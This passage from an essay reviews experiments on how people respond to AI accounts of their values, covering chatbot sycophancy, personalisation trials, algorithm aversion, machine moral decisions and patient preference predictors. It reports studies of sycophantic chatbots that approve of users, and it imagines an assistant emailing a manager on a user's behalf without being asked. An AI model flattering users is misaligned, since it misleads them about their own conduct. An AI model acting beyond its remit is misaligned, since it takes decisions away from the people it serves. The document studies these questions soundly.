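The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. If people rated the approving chatbot 5.5 for quality and the disapproving one 5.0, a neutral chatbot might have scored 5.0, which would mean that only approval changed the rating, or 5.5, which would mean that only disapproval did. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval anyway.

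The experiments may have varied approval rather than agreement, so they are clearer evidence for the effect of approval. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user, but it is still sycophantic because it is what the user hoped to hear.

An account of someone's values can be familiar without being flattering. A woman who thinks of herself as selfish would find the description "you put yourself first" familiar but unflattering, and "you care deeply about others" flattering but strange. In the experiment with invented predictions about investors, people may have believed the flattering ones more because they were flattering or because they were familiar, since most people already think fairly well of themselves.

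Park and colleagues' finding that people like advice that challenges them doesn't necessarily contradict this result. Their advisers offered another option for a decision people had yet to make, while the disapproving chatbot told people that they had already behaved badly. Ruth might enjoy hearing a good case for taking the promotion and still dislike an assistant that told her she had neglected her children for a year.

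### Five days with the same chatbot

Ruth has also used her assistant for a year, and habit alone might make her more likely to believe it. *Tailored to you* reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey version received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. The standard version had no information about the person beyond the current conversation.

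After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, people with the personalised versions were less willing to act on it than people with the standard version, by 0.34 points for the memory version (d = −0.35) and 0.39 points for the survey version (d = −0.41). These d values are larger than they would be if calculated as in most of the other experiments, because the researchers divided by only the variation left after their model accounted for stable differences between people.

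On the first day, the memory version's advice fared almost as badly as the survey version's, even though the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on and so knew no more about its users than the standard version did. The paper suggests that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know the user too early, but that would not easily explain this result.

The personalised versions shared instructions that the standard version lacked. These told the model that it was a personalised assistant with access to the user's personal context, that very few of its responses should be generic, and that it should weave in personal details. A model instructed to be personal but given no information about the user might presume too much or give advice that is too narrow, though the trial doesn't establish what went wrong. To find the effect of the information itself, a researcher should compare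 the two personalised versions on the first day, when they differed by only about 0.05 points.

When asked at the end, participants also didn't find the personalised versions creepier than the standard one. By then they did notice the personalisation, and rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them.

Willingness to act on the advice rose in all three groups. With the standard version, it rose by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly a third of a point between the first day and the fifth. It rose faster with the survey version, by about 0.13 points per session, so the gap between the two versions shrank from 0.39 points to about 0.2. People in all groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it.

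Familiarity should have this effect, but other things also changed over the five days. Each day had its own topic, and the paper's list runs from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation. Planning a conversation gives people advice to act on, which describing an ideal relationship may not do. People may also have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the advice more useful. To isolate familiarity, the researchers would have needed to vary the order of the topics and include people who first met the chatbot on the last day.

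In a final task that measured behaviour, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from the chatbot, some of them impossible. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible ones. Participants with the memory version accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than those with the standard version. This effect is small and comes from a test the trial hadn't planned, but it points in the opposite direction from the first day's ratings.

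The personalised versions drew on what people had said about themselves, and the researchers told the model not to speculate further. So we can't tell from the trial how people react when a chatbot draws its own conclusions about what they value, as Ruth's assistant did.

### How approval can look like accuracy

Approval has the best experimental support of these causes. Researchers varied it at random, and it changed what people thought of both the machine and themselves. The evidence for shared reasons is much weaker, since they made no detectable difference when the recommendation stayed the same. Familiarity was associated with acceptance in the Google DeepMind trial, but so were the changes in topic. People preferred informed imitations to random ones, which suggests that accuracy has some effect, but no experiment has varied the accuracy of an account of someone's values while keeping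 it equally pleasant to read.

People can also mistake the effect of approval for one of the other causes. Those who like a description of themselves will tend to call it accurate. They will probably find its reasons convincing, and an assistant that has taken their side for a year will feel like an old friend. If Ruth told an interviewer that she believed the assistant because it knew her so well, she might be sincere but mistaken about the reason.

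People sometimes accept an unwelcome account. One woman in the study by Yun and colleagues rated caring for nature 5 out of 6 among her values, while the model rated it 2 for her. She said she did care about nature but conceded that she wasn't doing much for it. A man who had been giving himself a comfortable explanation for choosing a PhD admitted that his wish to be rich had shown in his chats. In both cases the machine could cite something the person had said or failed to mention, and the person could check it against their own life.

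Two interview remarks are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they suggest when accuracy might matter more than approval. If the assistant told Ruth that she cared more about the promotion than about time with her children, she would probably reject this at first. She might reconsider if it showed her that she had turned down three free Fridays to work on the application.

### Accepting an account without letting the machine act on it

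People may accept a machine's account of their values but not want it to act for them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants could refuse all three advisers for the new tasks. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% must come from the adviser's role. The drafting tasks were different, which makes the middle figure harder to compare. One adviser had matched both the participant's supposed option and their reasons in all eight dilemmas, but this wasn't enough to make many people hand over a decision. Some may have refused because they couldn't see what the adviser would do in the new situation. The tasks were also imaginary, and people might delegate more readily when they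 are tired and busy.

People whose questionnaire showed a strong preference for one value over the other refused more often. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused in 17% of choices about consulting and 41% of choices about drafting, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the weakest. When the adviser would act for them, refusals were common in every group, and the strength of their preference made no reliable difference. Park and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. It is plausible, though, because people who know exactly what matters to them need advice less and have more to lose if a message in their name gets it wrong.

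The participants in the study by Yun and colleagues made a similar distinction. Almost all of them found the map of their conversations accurate, and almost all worried about what companies might do with such technology. These opinions are compatible, since an accurate profile is more useful to an advertiser or an employer than an inaccurate one. Ruth could agree with every word of the assistant's description and still be horrified if it emailed her manager to turn the promotion down.

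## How much authority people give a machine

If Ruth's assistant emailed her manager, she could object that a machine had made the decision, without disputing anything it had said about her. Experiments can easily miss this objection, because a participant who picks a human over a machine may doubt the machine's judgment or may simply not want a machine to make the final decision. Park and colleagues' participants seem to have cared about who made the final decision, since they refused their advisers about three times as often when an adviser would act for them as when they would only consult it.

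### Life-and-death decisions

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked Americans and Canadians about decisions on which somebody's life or freedom depends. Each participant read about either a human or a computer making the decision. They then rated whether it was appropriate for this decider to make it, whether it should be the one to do so, and whether anyone should forbid it. Together, the answers gave a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully acceptable):

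| Decision | Outcome | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | Four children died | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child | The child died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 |

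(Each row comes from a separate experiment with more than 200 people.)

The computer scored lower every time, even when the surgery succeeded, so people weren't just reacting to a bad result. But they may still have doubted its judgment, because one successful operation is little evidence of how reliable a computer is.

Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to what people think of machines' minds. People judge a mind by its agency (the ability to think and plan) and its experience (the ability to feel things such as pain or fear). In the parole experiment, participants rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20. These ratings statistically accounted for more than half of the difference in acceptability.

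That doesn't prove that people reject the computer because it can't feel. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may give it low ratings on everything. Bigman and Gray also tried to directly change people's beliefs about whether a computer has feelings. They had 240 people listen to a medical computer that either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. People rated the expressive computer higher for experience (1.95 against 1.14) but found it hardly more acceptable as the decision-maker for the surgery (2.43 against 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance). Bigman and Gray suspect that a computer with feelings also unnerves people, which would have cancelled out any benefit.

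People seemed more willing to accept a computer that only gave advice. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Of these, 64 chose a doctor who would first hear the computer's recommendation, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer. The result comes from a single question with no comparison group, and Bigman and Gray advise caution about it.

### Why a machine's goal can matter more than its accuracy

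The moral objection to machine decisions applies even when machines are accurate. Suppose a health insurer must decide whether to pay for a dying man's medicine. A program designed to buy as much health as possible with the insurer's money will reject the claim if the same sum would do more for ten other people. The man might accept the arithmetic and still think the decision wrong, because the insurer promised him this medicine when he signed up. An employee handling his case could notice the promise and decide that it matters here. The program will factor it in only if somebody thought of promises in advance and gave them a weight, and people disagree about what that weight should be.

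Making the program better at reaching its goal wouldn't help, because the man disputes the goal. He might add that whoever refuses him should be able to understand what the refusal means to him, and should have to answer for it.

*Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) found that many people seem to have something like this in mind. The paper defines "maximisation" as choosing the option expected to do best on an outcome fixed in advance and disregarding everything else. This resembles consequentialism, the theory that only consequences make an act right or wrong.

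In the first study, 707 people rated how likely an insurance company's algorithm and a human employee were to decide in this way. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. The difference was about the same for choosing who should receive advertisements and deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine.

In the second study, another 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to give one of seven decisions to an algorithm. They rated how likely they would be to switch to another company, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). The average was 1.81 for decisions about advertisements and 3.38 for decisions about prescriptions. People who felt that a decision involved their sense of right and wrong said they were more likely to switch (a correlation of .42).

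This isn't just because moral decisions tend to be important. In a later study, 405 people considered choices such as which of two groups a helicopter should rescue first from a flood. They read that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Those who saw more moral content in a decision preferred the human more strongly, even after Dietvorst and Bartels adjusted for how important participants thought the decision was.

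The last study, with 1,605 people, tested whether maximisation itself was the problem. Some participants read that the insurer would train its new decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits when deciding which medicines to cover. The averages on the same switching scale were:

| New decision-maker | No training mentioned | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
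| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

With no training mentioned, people were 0.81 points more inclined to leave over the algorithm than over the employee. When both had the same training, the difference was 0.42. On these figures, the belief that algorithms maximise explains about half of the objection. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that some of the other half may come from people expecting an employee to keep considering other things despite the training.

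The insurance setting complicates this test, because people may have taken "costs and benefits" to mean saving money at the customer's expense, and so objected to greed as well as to maximisation. But Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people also expect machines that give moral advice to judge only by results, and that they distrust advisers who reason that way.

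A supporter of machines can reply that an employee who bends the rules for a man with a good story may also bend them for people like himself. If the program saves more lives, insisting on a human means that some people die who would have lived, although nobody will know who they are. This reply is stronger when people agree on the goal, as they mostly do about a child's surgery, than when they disagree about it.

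In Ruth's choice, the goal is in dispute. An assistant that turned down the promotion to give her the most time with her children would ignore a promise she had made to a colleague, unless it had learned to take promises into account. The objection is much weaker against the assistant's description of her values, because she still decides what to do about the promise.

### Moral advice that people can ignore

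People object less to moral advice from a machine than to moral decisions by one. In a study by Meincke and colleagues, participants read advice from both GPT-4 and a professional ethics columnist, and split almost evenly over which they preferred. Landes and colleagues found that a language model's moral advice was as persuasive as a human philosopher's. These results fit with Bigman and Gray's if people mainly object to a machine making the final decision, because they can ignore advice.

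The machines also differed. GPT-4 wrote out an answer that people could judge, while people in the parole experiment saw only the computer's name, a picture of a supercomputer and a sentence about what government agencies used it for. So some of the change since 2018 may come from people seeing better machines. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people a language model's reasoning about a dilemma, then ask some of them whether to consider its advice and others whether to let it decide.

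Advice can also seem too authoritative if it pushes people towards an opinion. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Of the respondents, 49% asked for truthfulness. The trait they most often rejected was influencing users' opinions, which 18% didn't want and only 12 people asked for. The next most rejected trait was behaving like a human, at 5%.

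Some of the 18% wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others complained about political or commercial bias. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted both complaints under one heading, so the share defending their right to decide must be below 18%. But people wrote down whatever came to mind, and many who didn't mention influence might have objected to it if asked.

A machine that describes a person's values can hardly avoid influencing that person. Ruth's assistant said only that she cared more about something else than about the promotion. Most people in her position would hear that as a reason to turn the promotion down, even though the assistant never told her to.

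### Forecasts that people can change

If people want the last word, letting them change a machine's answer should make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) tested this with a statistical model that predicted American high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. All participants learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants in the first two studies then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

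The first study had 288 people in a university laboratory, about three-quarters of whom made this choice. When they had to take the model's forecasts as they were, 32% chose the model. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change the forecasts for only 10 of the 20 students, but by any amount, 73% chose it.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change:

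| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

If the model put a student at the 60th percentile, people allowed the smallest adjustment could submit anything from 58 to 62. An adjustment that small can't do much to correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles, but allowing it raised support for the model almost as much as allowing one five times as large. People seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecast than about being able to correct its mistakes.

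The participants who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model. Their changes often made its forecasts worse, but this cost them less than relying on their own forecasts would have done. The third study, with 818 people, shows the trade-off most clearly. After a first paid round of ten forecasts, made by a method that the researchers had assigned, participants chose how to make ten more:

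| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned whether each person's options included limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes made smaller errors overall. In the first round, people with limited changes were also no less satisfied than people with unlimited changes.

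Letting people change the model's forecasts in the first round made some of them more willing to use the model alone later, with 30% choosing to do so, compared with 12% of those who couldn't make changes. One reason may be that only the first group had made forecasts themselves and so had seen how inaccurate their own forecasts were.

People prefer to have a say whether a machine or a person is advising them. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the chance to make small changes to the forecasts raised the share who chose a statistical model from 46% to 69%, and raised the share who chose another participant's forecasts by nearly as much, from 21% to 41%. An experiment in which people must accept or reject a machine's forecasts whole will therefore count some of this preference as aversion to machines.

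Explaining a machine's predictions could in principle work just as well as letting people adjust them. Yeomans and colleagues had found that people resisted a joke recommender partly because they found it harder to understand than a human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation and adjustment in one experiment, which asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. A model also made predictions, with an average error of 80 bicycles. It calculated each prediction by adding up a separate effect for each condition. For example, it might start from 190 bicycles, add 60 for warm weather and 120 for the evening rush, subtract 70 for rain, and predict 300. About half of the participants saw graphs of these effects.

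Letting people change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, much as in the earlier experiments. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that chance could explain. People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that confirming an effect of that size would take about 1,300 participants.

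They also point out that people saw the graphs only once, before they chose, and may not have studied them. An explanation of a single prediction might have more effect. But people have to put in effort to benefit from an explanation, whereas the chance to change the answer is useful immediately.

### A patient who can no longer speak

Some people can't correct a judgment about themselves. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Doctors revive her, but the lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

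In many countries, relatives in this position must try to decide as the patient would have decided, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review that found they were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues describe relatives' accuracy as only slightly better than chance. Guessing between two treatments would be right half the time, so being right two-thirds of the time is a modest improvement for people who may have known the patient all her life. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

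A patient preference predictor is a proposed statistical model that would use what similar people say they would want to estimate what a patient wants. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* described a forerunner in 2007. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion. Suppose 850 of 1,000 women similar to a patient said they would refuse artificial feeding in her condition. The predictor would then estimate an 85% chance that she would refuse it.

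The 2007 proposal discusses giving this prediction to the family, who would keep the final say, and, more radically, using it instead of the family. The prediction would be equally accurate either way.

Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this kind fails to respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that a decision about a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not what people of her age or income tend to want. S might belong to the 15%. Even if she did want to refuse, the predictor would be right because of her demographic group, while her own reason might be that she watched her grandmother die slowly.

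Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, or P4, that draws on the patient's own words. They would build it by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. That text could include the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions, ideally with permission she gave while she was well. The designers could train the model on the medical material more often than on her shopping history, to give the medical material more weight.

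The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. The last prediction matters because some patients would rather have a husband decide than a program, even if the program would guess their wishes more accurately.

This reply answers the complaint about the data better than the complaint about reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, for example, argued that a P4 couldn't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that this depends on what "understand" means, and that not every preference comes from reasoning. The objection can also apply to family members, which the critics may not want. S's husband could guess correctly by imagining what he would want for himself,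 and the family's decision would then rest on reasons that weren't hers either.

Starke and Jox had also doubted that such a system could soon overcome its technical problems, but they later helped build a predictor that partly resembles the P4. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey about health, ageing and retirement. One version of the model used demographics, another used information likely to appear in health records, and the most personal used richer information about what the individual wanted. Accuracy reached 70.6%, which the developers consider at least as good as typical figures for relatives.

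That is encouraging, but the figures for relatives come from other studies, and a survey about retirement is weak evidence about a 26-year-old. The prototype also used different methods from those Earp and colleagues propose. By April 2026 they hadn't finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

Testing a program that predicts a patient's wishes will be difficult, because a patient too ill to state her wishes can't say whether the prediction was right. Even if she recovered, the experience might have changed what she wanted. Researchers usually ask healthy people to imagine being ill, and then check how well a relative or a program predicts their answers. The resulting accuracy figures measure how well others predict what healthy people expect to want, which may differ from what they would want if they were ill.

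According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), earlier research found strong support for patient preference predictors among patients. In the paper's own interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, 21 liked the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. A common theme was that the relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care.

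These relatives wanted much the same thing as the people who let the doctor hear the computer's recommendation. The P4's supporters mostly agree. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that families and doctors could give the predictions some weight without following them blindly.

But a relative with the last word can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a daughter would be right about her father's wishes in 67 cases out of 100 and a predictor in 71. If she follows the predictor only when it agrees with her, she will still be right in 67. To do better, she has to defer to the predictor in some cases where they disagree, and it has to be right in more of those cases than she is. In the forecasting experiments, participants who made a good forecast worse lost part of their own bonus, whereas the daughter's mistakes would affect her father.

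Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style, two of the scholars who responded to the proposal, that would let patients correct the predictions themselves. A P4 would draft a person's instructions while that person is still well. A man who read in the draft that he would refuse a ventilator could change that if it was wrong, and discuss it with his family. Few people write such instructions now, and correcting a draft is easier than starting with an empty form. The drawback is that a plausible draft might persuade him that he had always wanted what was in it.

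### Whether correction matters more than accuracy

In the experiments on adjustment, the model was equally accurate whether or not people could change its forecasts, so its accuracy can't explain why support rose from 32% to 76% in one study and from 47% to about 70% in the next.

Accuracy can have an even larger effect, though. In another experiment, Bigman and Gray had 201 people choose whether a doctor or a computer should make the moral decision about the child's surgery. If they chose the computer, its decision would be final. When each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it.

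However, the comparison had to be obvious. Other participants read about only the doctor or only the computer, and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. These participants found neither the doctor nor the computer more acceptable at a 95% success rate than at 75%. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, too, most people who had watched the model outperform them still bet on themselves. Greater accuracy seems to persuade people when the advantage is large and they see the two success rates side by side.

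None of these experiments varied both accuracy and the chance to make corrections, so they can't show which matters more in general. For judgments about a person's values, the chance to make corrections probably matters more, because nobody can produce accuracy figures for them. An assistant can't show Ruth that it is right about people's values 95% of the time, but it can let her change what it has written about her.

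No one has tested this with value profiles, and Ruth would probably insist on more freedom than the forecasters had. She gave time with her children 40 points, and the assistant gave it 70. If she could change the assistant's figure by only 10 points, she could lower it only to 60, and she might well find it absurd for software to limit what she cares about.

If Ruth could make unlimited changes, she could put the figure back to 40. She would still be using the assistant but would have rejected its judgment, and a company that counted only how many customers kept using their profiles would miss that rejection. But people in the second forecasting study used only about half to two-thirds of the change the rules allowed. Ruth might lower the 70 to 60, feel that the profile was now her own, and leave it there. Her weight on advice would be 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67, which is more than participants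 in the label experiments gave to advice they couldn't edit.
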